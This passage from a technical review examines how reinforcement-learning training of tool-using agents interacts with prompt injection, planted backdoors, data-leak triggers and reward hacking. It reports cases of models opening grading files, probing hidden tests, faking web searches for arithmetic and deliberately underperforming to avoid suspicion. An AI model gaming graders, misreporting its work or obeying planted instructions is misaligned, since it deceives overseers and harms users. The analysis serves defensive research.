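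For the larger model, including attacks in training added little on the ToolHazard tests but helped considerably on AgentDojo. Mou and colleagues also trained this model on three kinds of attack and tested it on three others. Attack success fell from 37.2 to 26.9 percent, which they present as evidence that resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. But ordinary training alone lowered it to 28.8 percent, so training on attacks accounted for less than 2 points of the drop. The tables have no error bars, and a difference this small could easily be noise.

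Reward-based training also becomes inefficient as the agent improves. If the agent obeys only 1 percent of hidden instructions, about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts will include one in which it obeys. The other groups provide no training signal about resisting. A 1 percent success rate may still be useful to an attacker who can try the same agent hundreds of times.

### Training toward the response to a clean page

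In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) train a model without using a reward. They assume the model already behaves well when there is no attack, and train it to behave the same way when there is one.

A frozen copy of the model invents a small task with working tools and then solves it. The copy also writes hidden instructions to insert in some of the tool replies. A second copy, the student, reads the transcript either with or without these insertions. At each token the agent wrote, training moves the student's probabilities toward those the frozen copy gave after the clean transcript. The loss is

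L = Σ KL(frozen copy after clean text ‖ student after clean or injected text)

where the sum covers only the agent's own tokens.

Suppose the frozen copy reads clean search results in the Utzon example and gives a probability of 0.9 to answering 2003 and 0.1 to searching again. The student reads the same results with a hidden instruction and gives 0.45 to answering, 0.05 to searching and 0.5 to obeying. Treating each choice as one token, the loss is

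0.9 · log(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.05) = log 2 = 0.69

The loss reaches 0 when the student stops giving any probability to obeying the hidden instruction and returns to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss excludes the instruction's tokens, as it does with the ordinary mask, so the agent learns to resist the instruction without being trained to write it.

Unlike reinforcement learning, this method gives the student a training signal on every injected example, even if the student would almost never obey the injected instruction. But the student always continues from the frozen copy's clean actions, so it doesn't practice stopping once it has begun to obey. An agent generating its own attempts would sometimes get that practice. The student also inherits the frozen copy's mistakes.

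### When the agent should follow a tool's instructions

An agent that ignored all instructions in tool output would avoid every injection, but it could not complete many tasks. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks an agent to change a password, and the service replies that the agent must enter a verification code sent to the user's inbox. The original model read the code and changed the password. A model trained with an earlier defence, SecAlign++, stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task by itself.

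SecAlign++ uses DPO to make the model prefer answers to the user's request over answers to a hidden instruction. Dhouib and colleagues think such training teaches the model to ignore any directions in untrusted text, because the training examples often treat following them as wrong and rarely as right. So for RAISED, they steered the invented tasks toward cases where a tool's reply contains a necessary next step, sometimes phrased much like an attack.

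On seven example tasks of this kind for Gemma-4-12B, the original model and the RAISED model finished all seven, SecAlign++ left four unfinished, and a model trained with SFT finished none. The examples were chosen or designed to illustrate the failure, so these counts don't measure how common it is.

Benchmark results give a better idea of the cost. AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, includes helpful instructions from third parties as well as hostile ones. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that Gemma completed without an attack, and the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

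| Defence | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter | 84.5 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 37.9 |
| SFT | 73.2 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

All three training methods stopped nearly all the attacks, and the small differences between them are within run-to-run variation. They differed mainly in how much they reduced the model's ability to do its tasks. On AgentDyn, the SFT model failed most of the tasks that the original model could do, while RAISED lost less than two points.

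The SFT model learned from a public set of tool-use examples, which could account for part of its poor result. When Dhouib and colleagues trained all methods on that set, AgentDyn task success was 17.5 percent with SFT, 48.6 with DPO and 55.5 with the RAISED loss, so the choice of loss made a large difference. Using the invented tasks raised the RAISED result to 60.0 percent, and removing the deliberate cases of useful tool instructions lowered it to 56.7.

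A defence can also achieve a low attack rate while making the agent less useful during an attack. PromptGuard 2 deletes any tool reply it classifies as hostile, including any information the agent needed. On AgentDojo with attacks present, Gemma completed 64.0 percent of the users' tasks without a defence, 42.9 percent with PromptGuard 2 and 80.5 percent with RAISED.

RAISED also lowered attack success on AgentDyn from 17.6 to 1.9 percent for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, and left ordinary task success at 25.0 percent. For Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most attacks, it lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 5.8 to 0.9 percent. But putting markers around tool text and telling this model not to follow instructions inside them gave the same 0.9 percent, with slightly better performance on ordinary tasks. The same markers didn't help Gemma, whose attack success rate rose to 43.9 percent. Evidently,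 some models can use markers if the prompt explains them, while others need training.

These results apply to attacks written in advance. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that adapts to the defended model, but it usually found no successful attack to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of security. If Ye and colleagues are right, it matters most whether RAISED improved the model's ability to tell who is speaking or only taught it to recognise more attacks. In Gemma's middle layers, a hidden instruction changed the internal activations about half as much after training as before (0.23 instead of 0.45 on a relative scale). This fits either explanation, and applying the role probes to a RAISED model could help decide between them.

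### Refusals after search training

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, studied a different failure, in which the harmful request comes from the user. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models to answer harmless questions with a search engine, and masked the retrieved text throughout. When asked directly for something harmful, the trained models refused about as often as before, and usually searched for something safe instead, such as the legal consequences of a crime. But when a short trigger made the model start searching before it could refuse, it often wrote a series of harmful queries. A safety score for these queries fell by up to 68.6 percent for Qwen and 69.6 percent for Llama, relative to the models before search training. The trigger came from the user or from words the researchers placed at the start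 of the model's response, never from a tool. The models had become too willing to search on the actual user's behalf, rather than mistaking a web page for the user as in an injection. A defence that taught them to ignore instructions in tool output wouldn't correct this. The study shows that reinforcement learning can weaken safety training even when the mask is correct and the training questions are harmless.

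### Could masking or prediction change injection success?

None of these experiments varied whether tool text was a training target, and no published study seems to have varied this and measured the effect on injections. The closest comparison is *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024), which varied the weight of prompt tokens in SFT from 0 to 1. It found that small weights helped on some tasks and large ones on others, but it measured task performance, not security. How training on tool text affects injections is therefore unknown, and the arguments below are hypotheses.

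Masking tool text during training might make injections less successful. Ye and colleagues suggest a possible reason when discussing user text. A model's activations at each token have to help it both understand later text and predict the next token. If training masks a piece of text, its activations no longer have to help predict the next token and can specialise in understanding. For tool text, this might leave more room to represent where the text came from. Training the model to write tool text might also weaken the difference between its own turns and its tools' replies, which could make forged reasoning more convincing. Ye and colleagues didn't test either effect.

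One hypothesis is that training an agent to predict tool output makes injections less successful. To predict tool text well, a model has to distinguish it from the agent's own text. Suppose a passage begins like private reasoning 90 percent of the time in the agent's turns and 1 percent of the time in tool replies, and the two kinds of turn are equally common. A model that ignored the tags would predict 45.5 percent for both. Its loss on a tool reply that doesn't begin this way would be −log 0.545 = 0.61, compared with 0.01 for a model that used the tags. If tool replies are masked out of the loss, this reason to use the tags disappears. Hidden instructions might also stand out to a model trained to predict tool replies, as other strange replies would.

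This advantage might not extend to instructions that imitate the user. Training normally leaves the user's messages out of the loss, so a model that predicts only tool text and its own turns doesn't have to learn how those messages differ from tool replies. The advantage may also shrink within a passage, because after the first few words of an instruction, the preceding words predict the next ones better than the tag does. Prediction training could therefore strengthen the reliance on wording that Ye and colleagues found.

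To test these hypotheses, researchers could train two agents from the same checkpoint with the same reward, one with the usual mask and one with an added observation-prediction loss. They would also need a control, because prediction training can change an agent for reasons unrelated to what it predicts. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the true next observations with mismatched ones from the same environment in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* Training still increased the number of tasks the agent could solve at least once in 64 attempts, even when the reward contained no information about the environment. Comparing the first two agents with a third trained on mismatched tool replies would show whether any change in injection success comes from learning what tools return. Researchers should also test all three agents on tasks with legitimate tool instructions,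 since an agent that had stopped following any tool instructions would otherwise look secure.

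## How masked tool text can still change the model

A false year or a hidden instruction in a tool's output can mislead an agent while the text is in its context. Training can make the effect last, so the agent also behaves differently on later tasks where the text doesn't appear. This can happen even when the loss excludes every token the tools returned, because the loss still covers what the agent wrote before and after them.

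### Reading, copying and calling

Suppose the agent in the Utzon example finds a page that gives the correct year and also recommends a travel agency. The agent answers 2003, repeats the recommendation and receives an advantage of +1. The update then includes these terms:

Calling: (+1) · ∇ log π(query | question)

Reading: (+1) · ∇ log π(2003 | question, query, page)

Copying: (+1) · ∇ log π(recommendation | question, query, page, 2003)

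The mask removes only the term for the page itself.

The tool text an agent reads changes what it writes next, and training can reinforce what it writes. The effect can also pass from one model to another. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a strong agent collect transcripts in an environment where some tool replies or web pages contained a hidden instruction to leak the user's data. They then trained smaller agents on the transcripts with SFT. After this training, the rate at which the smaller agents obeyed the same instruction rose from 17 to 100 percent on customer service tasks and from 41 to 92 percent on web tasks. Masking the tool text would not prevent this, because the strong agent wrote the harmful action itself, and the action is a normal training target.

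A model can also learn something useful from masked text it reads. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs with a textbook it could search, and left the book's text out of the loss. When tested without the book, the model's accuracy rose from 55.7 to 71.7 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for the same model trained without a book. The difference may reflect what the model learned from reading, but the two runs also used different rewards.

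*Copying* tool text into the agent's own output brings it into the loss, which R-Search did on purpose with quoted evidence. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) goes further and rewrites retrieved facts as reasoning that doesn't use the search engine, then trains the model on that text so it can later answer from memory. The method treats everything the search engine returns as correct, so if a source is wrong or hostile, the model memorises its errors.

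*Calling* follows the same formula as obeying a hidden instruction. If q is the probability that the agent calls a source, and R_call and R_alone are the average rewards with and without the call, the log-odds of calling change on average in proportion to

q · (1 − q) · (R_call − R_alone)

Reward therefore reinforces consulting a source only if doing so helps. Before training, the model in the textbook study did worse with a book than without one. When Kong and colleagues rewarded only correct proofs, the share of attempts that consulted the book fell from 36.9 to 6.7 percent. Adding a bonus for consulting it raised the share to 79.9 percent.

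### A rare habit that reward made common

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on calling and copying. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model. It often appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a *trigger*.

The researchers first gave Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 a rare habit of sending the user's question to an outside server. They then trained both models with GRPO on ordinary questions, using unmodified rewards and a loss that covered only the model's own turns. The server returned correct answers, so attempts that consulted it usually earned higher rewards.

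| Measure | Before RL, percent | After RL, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the server, training questions | 0–0.2 | 40–98 |
| Calls to the server, held-out questions | About 0–1 | 13–30 |
| Promoted brand in answers, Qwen3-8B | 7 | 68 |
| Insecure code, Qwen3-8B | 6 | 72 |
| Insecure code, Qwen3-8B without the planted habit | 2 | 2 |

The wide range on training questions comes partly from variation between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98 percent in the main experiment but 40 to 65 percent in three repeats.

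According to the formula for calling, the call rate should stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly. Each training step for Qwen3-8B used 64 attempts, so a model that calls the server 0.2 percent of the time does so about once every eight steps. At that rate, the factor q · (1 − q), where q is the call rate, is 0.002. When the model calls the server half the time, the factor is 0.25, so the same difference in reward has 125 times the effect. In the main run, the measured call rate stayed at zero for 144 steps and then climbed to nearly 100 percent by step 300.

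Lai and colleagues also found that attempts with a tool call had higher advantages from about step 80, before calls became common. This supports reward as the cause. But the measured call rate was exactly zero until step 144, which doesn't quite fit, so the measurement probably missed some early calls.

In a Qwen3-8B run, the call rate rose from about 2 to 97 percent while accuracy on the training questions rose from 44 to 97 percent. Most of the accuracy gain probably came from the server's answers rather than better reasoning, but a developer who watched only the reward would have thought that training was going very well.

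The attack works only if someone planted the habit before reinforcement learning, the training environment allows access to the outside network, and the server stays available and gives better answers than the model. In the experiments, the server had answers to all the training questions, which came from public datasets. A real attacker's server might have answers to only some of them, which would make R_call − R_alone smaller.

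The initial habit must also be strong enough. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600 steps with a version of Qwen3-8B in which the habit was planted more weakly, training didn't amplify it. A call rate of 0.2 percent would give about 77 calls in 600 steps even if it never rose, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would probably give none, leaving nothing to reinforce.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, saw the same problem in a simpler task. They rewarded models only for writing a particular film quotation. A model that already wrote it about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so reliably, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never did. The planted habit spread from an even lower rate, so there is no fixed threshold. Learning depends on whether the behaviour turns up often enough in the attempts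 sampled during training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always favor the habit that earns the most reward. *Echo Chamber* (2025), a study of small models trained on mathematics, found that reinforcement learning tends to amplify one of the solution styles learned in pretraining. This was usually the most accurate style, but when the researchers doubled the amount of another style in the pretraining data, the model settled on that one and did worse.

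### What remained without the source

In the brand experiment, the server added to its correct answers a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers, and a request that the agent repeat it. The reward depended only on the answer to the original question. Lai and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 103 new questions about which printer to buy. During training, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7 to 68 percent, while mentions of Creality, the brand the model had preferred, fell from 64 to 21 percent.

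The insecure-code experiment is stronger evidence that the change was in the weights, because the researchers counted only responses where the model had not contacted the server. The effect was much smaller in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, where the rate of insecure code rose from 8–12 percent to 18–22 percent.

A simple calculation shows how copying could have this effect. Suppose the log-odds of naming a brand are u + v, where v is the model's general tendency to name it and u is the effect of a recommendation in its context. With v = −2.2 and u = 2.2, the model names the brand 10 percent of the time without the recommendation and 50 percent of the time with it. The gradient is the same for u and v, so if training raises their sum by 4, each rises by 2. The model then names the brand 98 percent of the time with the recommendation and 45 percent of the time without it. In a real model, u might account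 for more of the increase, which would leave a weaker preference for the brand when the recommendation is absent.

Lai and colleagues give at most part of the explanation for why training reinforced the copying. They say that the copied text and the correct answer were part of the same successful attempt, so both received a positive advantage. But by the zero-sum result of Shen and colleagues, if an agent that has read the server's reply is equally likely to succeed whether or not it repeats the recommendation, the updates for repeating it and omitting it cancel over many attempts.

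The agent may have learned to repeat the whole reply, including the correct answer. An agent that ignored the reply would have left out the recommendation, but it would also have been wrong more often.

Training can also reinforce text by chance, even when the text has no effect on the reward, because it samples only a few of an agent's possible outputs. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions. They collected false statements from the reasoning in attempts that ended with the right answer, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. After the update that included a statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.

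The models learned false statements they later retracted almost as strongly as ones they didn't retract, so training can reinforce text that doesn't support the final answer. The effect was larger on hard questions, which fits the larger advantages that GRPO gives to rare successes. A small KL penalty reduced the effect by only 0.52 points.

The comparison doesn't isolate the role of reward, because the models never trained on the questions behind the control statements. False statements from failed attempts at the training questions would be a better control. The models also invented these statements themselves, so applying the result to copied tool text is an inference. Copied tokens usually have high probabilities and small gradients, but a source can return the same sentence in thousands of attempts.

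The server experiments also do not fully separate the effect of copying the insecure code from the effect of reading it. Without the planted habit, Qwen3-8B never contacted the server, so it neither read nor copied the code. A run that let the agent copy the code but masked the copied tokens would show how much of the effect came from training on them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to repeat the recommendation, with replies such as "I won't copy that message about Bambu Lab." In the experiments without the advertisement, it still learned to contact the server. Resistance to hidden instructions can therefore stop an agent from copying a source's text without making it less likely to call the source. The model might also have been less suspicious of something subtler than an advertisement.

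### Backdoors that reward leaves in place

The habit of contacting the server spread because it occurred during training and earned reward. Many backdoor behaviors neither occur during training nor earn reward, so training on the final result has little effect on them.

Boisvert and colleagues started with a customer service agent that had a backdoor, which made it leak user data when a trigger was present. They trained it with GRPO on 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes through the tasks, the agent's success rate had risen from 35.4 to 45.3 percent. When the trigger was present, it still leaked data in 99.6 percent of tasks, compared with 99.7 percent before training.

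Without the trigger, the agent rarely had occasion to leak data, so there were no leaks for training to discourage. Adding the trigger to the training tasks might not have helped, because a reward based only on the user's task doesn't penalise a leak if the agent still completes the task.

Two later studies found much the same. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the agents repaired software, and the backdoor made them send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor came from pretraining and made a terminal agent run an attacker's program. The table shows how often each backdoor worked when its trigger was present:

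| Study and model | Before RL, percent | After RL, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7B | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B | 8 | 7 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | 20 | 20 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30B | 7 | 8 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B, common trigger | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B, rare trigger | 13.8 | 10.5 |

Hu and colleagues counted a success if the backdoor worked in at least one of 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower than the rate they report.

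In the software study, SFT on clean examples had a much larger effect, cutting the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent. But the SFT stage lasted 3,000 updates and the reinforcement learning only 150 steps, so the comparison isn't fair. In a second test of the largest model, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test cases, this could easily be chance.

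### Limiting what a source can teach

Controlling which sources an agent can reach during training helps protect against reading, copying and calling. If the environment blocks the attacker's server, the agent gets no answers from it that could earn reward, and no text to copy. This is practical for an agent that needs only a code interpreter and a fixed set of documents, but harder for one that needs the open web.

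Developers can also record which sources each attempt used, and test the trained agent with a source removed. Kong and colleagues' textbook agent proved 79.5 percent of theorems with its book and 71.7 percent without it, so most of its improvement didn't depend on having the book. The agents that learned to contact the server would probably have done far worse without access to it.

To reduce learning from copied text, the training code could find long passages that the agent repeats from tool replies and leave them out of the loss. This would also exclude passages that are useful evidence, and it would miss paraphrases. Checking whether a copied passage is relevant to the task would be more selective. Neither check changes the credit given to the tool call. Developers should also test the model on subjects the reward doesn't cover, comparing its answers before and after training, since the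 preference for Bambu Lab appeared only when the model was asked about printers.

Subtracting a penalty c from the reward for each unauthorised call can directly discourage such calls. The difference in the formula becomes R_call − c − R_alone, so the penalty must exceed the benefit of the call to make calling the worse option. If an agent is right 97 percent of the time with a source and 44 percent without it, and a correct answer earns 1, the penalty must be above 0.53.

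Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, tested a reward of this kind on Qwen3.5-4B. For each of 1,500 training tasks, they specified how much authority the agent needed, for example to change files or contact outside systems. The reward fell when the agent exceeded that authority, even if the environment blocked the action. On 500 held-out tasks, the share of attempts with excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent, while the share that completed the task safely rose from 64.4 to 98.5 percent. These figures are for the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run completed 97.6 percent of attempts safely, and the other two about 86 percent.

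Training an agent to refuse harmful requests is no substitute for penalising unnecessary use of powerful tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice between tools with limited access and more powerful tools they didn't need. After general safety training, two models refused far more harmful requests, but the rate at which they chose the powerful tools fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one model and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. Supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with a penalty for using these tools unnecessarily, lowered the rate in Qwen3-8B from 64.9 to 27.0 percent.

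A penalty can teach an agent to avoid a call only if the agent sometimes makes that call during training. The penalty would not affect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training, and neither does a reward for completing the task. Tu and Tu therefore recommend using their method in addition to permission checks and isolated environments, which can block a forbidden call the first time an agent tries it.

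## Whether agents learn to steer tools toward favourable returns

Permission checks limit which calls an agent can make, but the agent still chooses among the permitted ones. A coding agent usually needs permission to run a project's tests and to edit its files. It can then make a failing test pass by fixing the program or by changing the test, and it may earn the same reward either way.

### From a rewarded return to a favoured call

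The argument that training teaches steering has two premises. One is that training credits a tool call with the reward that follows its return, as GRPO does by giving the whole attempt one advantage. The other is that different calls bring back different text. If T(o | a) is the probability that the tool returns o after call a, and R(o) is the average reward once the agent has read o, the average reward for the call is

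R(a) = Σ T(o | a) · R(o)

Training can't change T, but it does change how often the agent makes each call, and therefore which returns the agent gets.

In the Utzon example, suppose one query returns the year of the prize 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent. If the agent answers correctly 90 percent of the time after reading the year and 30 percent of the time without it, the average reward is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.78 with the first query and 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.54 with the second. As long as the agent sometimes tries both, training moves it toward the first.

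Agents learn to search well by steering tools toward favourable returns, and this is a large part of what tool training is for. Steering can also go further than a developer expects. For example, Lai and colleagues' agents came to rely on an outside server that returned correct answers.

Steering does harm only if some tool return raises the score without improving the result. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program that fails a test, and it earns a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. Trying to repair the program works 30 percent of the time. Changing the test to accept the faulty output always produces a pass, so it earns 0.7 more reward on average, but it leaves the program broken.

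GRPO gives rare successes large advantages, so it reinforces changing the test most strongly on tasks that the agent can't solve otherwise. If the agent changes the test in 1 percent of attempts, about 15 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one such attempt. If that attempt is the only success in its group, its advantage is +3.87. By this calculation, broken or impossible tasks in the training data are especially risky.

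### Five cases

The table asks of five kinds of behaviour whether they are steering, and whether they can do harm:

| Behaviour | Does the agent choose it for the return? | Can the score rise without a better result? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a better query | Yes | Only if the reference answer is wrong |
| Looking for a source that agrees | Yes | If the grader rewards support |
| Changing a file or test that a tool will read | Yes | Yes |
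| Making a call for show | No | If the grader rewards the call |
| Pressing a simulated user or judge | Sometimes | If their approval earns reward |

An agent that wrongly guesses that Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in 1993 could keep searching for "Utzon Pritzker 1993" until it finds a page that repeats the error. An exact-match reward gives it nothing, because the answer is still wrong. A grader that scores how well the cited pages support the answer might give it full marks, and training could then reinforce this kind of search.

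An agent gains nothing from editing a test until the agent or the grader later runs it. The edit earns credit only because training passes the later reward back to it.

Calling a tool only to appear to do research is reward hacking, but it isn't steering. The grader rewards the appearance of research, so the agent would do just as well if the tool returned a blank page. The predictable but useless terminal output that sometimes appeared under ECHO wasn't the result of steering either, because ECHO's prediction loss gave the agent's commands no credit.

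Whether an agent gains by pressuring a person, or a model playing one, depends on what is rewarded. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained agents with GRPO on shop and booking tasks in which another model played the customer. Like search results, the customer's replies are text that the agent doesn't write but can influence. In the shop tasks, success depends on what the agent does, so persuading the customer to be satisfied with less should gain it little. If the reward were the customer's rating, the same pressure could increase it.

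Researchers saw this problem before agents with long chains of tool calls became common. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) as one of several demonstrations of this behaviour in language models. A judge that grades only the final answer sends nothing back to the agent during the task, so flattering it is reward hacking without steering. The judge becomes a tool if the agent can show it a draft and then revise the draft.

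### Calls made for show

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) coined the term *tool-call hacking* for when research agents earn high reward without basing their reasoning on what their tools return. They added a knowledge graph to the web search and page browser of an agent called DeepResearcher, then retrained it with rewards for correct formatting and answers. After retraining, 94.6 percent of its calls were web searches and only 3.2 percent opened pages.

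That imbalance is weak evidence for the name, because an agent can overuse one tool and still read every result. In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's reply with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. They call this a consistent pattern but give only one example and no rate. The example also shows only that the agent carried on after an empty reply, not that it ignored good ones.

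The proposed remedy, Proof-of-Use, makes the agent start each step after a tool reply by stating whether the reply was helpful and which numbered passages it used. The reward is the average of three parts.

The first part of the reward is +1 for a valid statement and −1 for an invalid one, averaged over the steps. The second part tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent called a reply helpful, the training code replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns +0.6, and no change earns 0. The third part scores the answer. Early in training, it mostly measures whether the cited passages support the answer. As accuracy improves, it increasingly measures whether the answer is correct.

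Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way, first with SFT on transcripts from GPT-5 and then with GRPO. A judging model scored the answers on seven question-answering datasets, and Proof-of-Use beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all of them, for example by 67.2 to 61.7 on HotpotQA and 78.0 to 67.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt Proof-of-Use less. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

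It is less clear whether the evidence rewards caused these gains. SFT alone reached 45.5 on HotpotQA, so reinforcement learning helped, but the main comparison doesn't include an agent trained from the same SFT start with an ordinary reward. On every dataset, the gains were smaller when measured by word overlap with the reference answer than by the judge's score. On TriviaQA, they were 1.6 points by word overlap and 7.5 by the judge's score. GPT-4o-mini appears to have judged answers in both training and testing, so the agent may partly have learned to write answers that this model scores highly.

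The new reward can also be gamed. Late in training, the published formula gives an agent about (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33 for answering correctly from memory without searching. If the agent first makes a pointless search and correctly marks the reply as unhelpful, it receives +1 for a valid statement. This doubles its reward to (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, even if it scores 0 on the evidence test.

The evidence test could also make the agent easier to mislead with plausible false results. When the agent calls a reply unhelpful, the training code inserts a passage that looks relevant but need not be true, and rewards the agent for becoming more inclined to say "yes". The early emphasis on support also gives the agent an incentive to look for sources that agree with it.

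A similar behaviour reached users with GPT-5.1. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes *calculator hacking*, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this was the most frequent misaligned behaviour the company measured in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

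In the ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues sampled, the rate was 11.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. Before looking at these conversations, they had GPT-5.4 continue older ones and forecast a rate of 1.7 for it. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which suggests that habits involving tools are hard to measure without realistic tools.

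Williams and colleagues class calculator hacking as reward hacking, but don't trace it to a particular reward. A grader that gave credit for visible use of the web would explain it, since a sum is about the easiest browser call to make. If so, the badly specified reward fully accounts for the behaviour, and nothing suggests that the model was choosing calls for what they returned.

Calculator hacking is deceptive because it presents arithmetic as a search. Using a calculator is legitimate when a task requires it. In *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025), for example, an agent opened an online calculator to solve a numerical task that a small model would find difficult without a tool.

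### Models that look for the grader

A model can also learn to act on what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

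The models were an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run for capabilities without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in percent:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

On 14 coding tests, the researchers set the programming style the grader preferred against styles preferred by users, preferred by OpenAI's leadership or required by invented European laws. The models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at applying whatever they had read in the documents. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in this run, though it is one run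 of one model.

Promises and programming style aren't tool calls, but the same models also used their tools to look for the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that checkpoints opened grading scripts or ran searches aimed at the grader in up to a third of samples on some tests. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, a model found a hidden grading file and added irrelevant text processing to its program because the file checked for it. This closely fits the definition of harmful steering, since the model acted on the file's contents in a way that helped its score but not the program. But early and late checkpoints both looked for the grader, so the rates don't establish that training taught this behaviour.

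Newer models have done similar things. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. In transcripts that OpenAI published in 2026, a model given an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted, and whether they would catch its workaround.

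In the METR and Anthropic cases, the models used their tools to get information from the test system, which makes these cases stronger examples of steering than calculator hacking. However, they are weaker evidence about what causes steering, because neither compares the model before and after reinforcement learning. A model might also have learned from its pretraining data that tests decide its score.

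Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues also summarise, gives more direct evidence about the cause. The model's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When researchers shifted the activity away from the pattern associated with the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Some of the reward therefore depended on the model's representation of the grader, but the experiment doesn't establish which tool calls that representation affected.

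### Withholding credit for later steps

The cleanest evidence that credit for later returns can teach harmful steering comes from a method designed to prevent it, Farquhar and colleagues' *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and everything earned afterwards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, which the overseer must give without seeing what the step led to.

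One of their experiments has two steps. An agent first writes ten tests for a programming task, and a judging model scores whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover the task. The agent then writes a program and earns the share of its own tests that the program passes. The figures below are invented to show how the credit works:

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
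| Reward for the program | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.9 | 0.9 |

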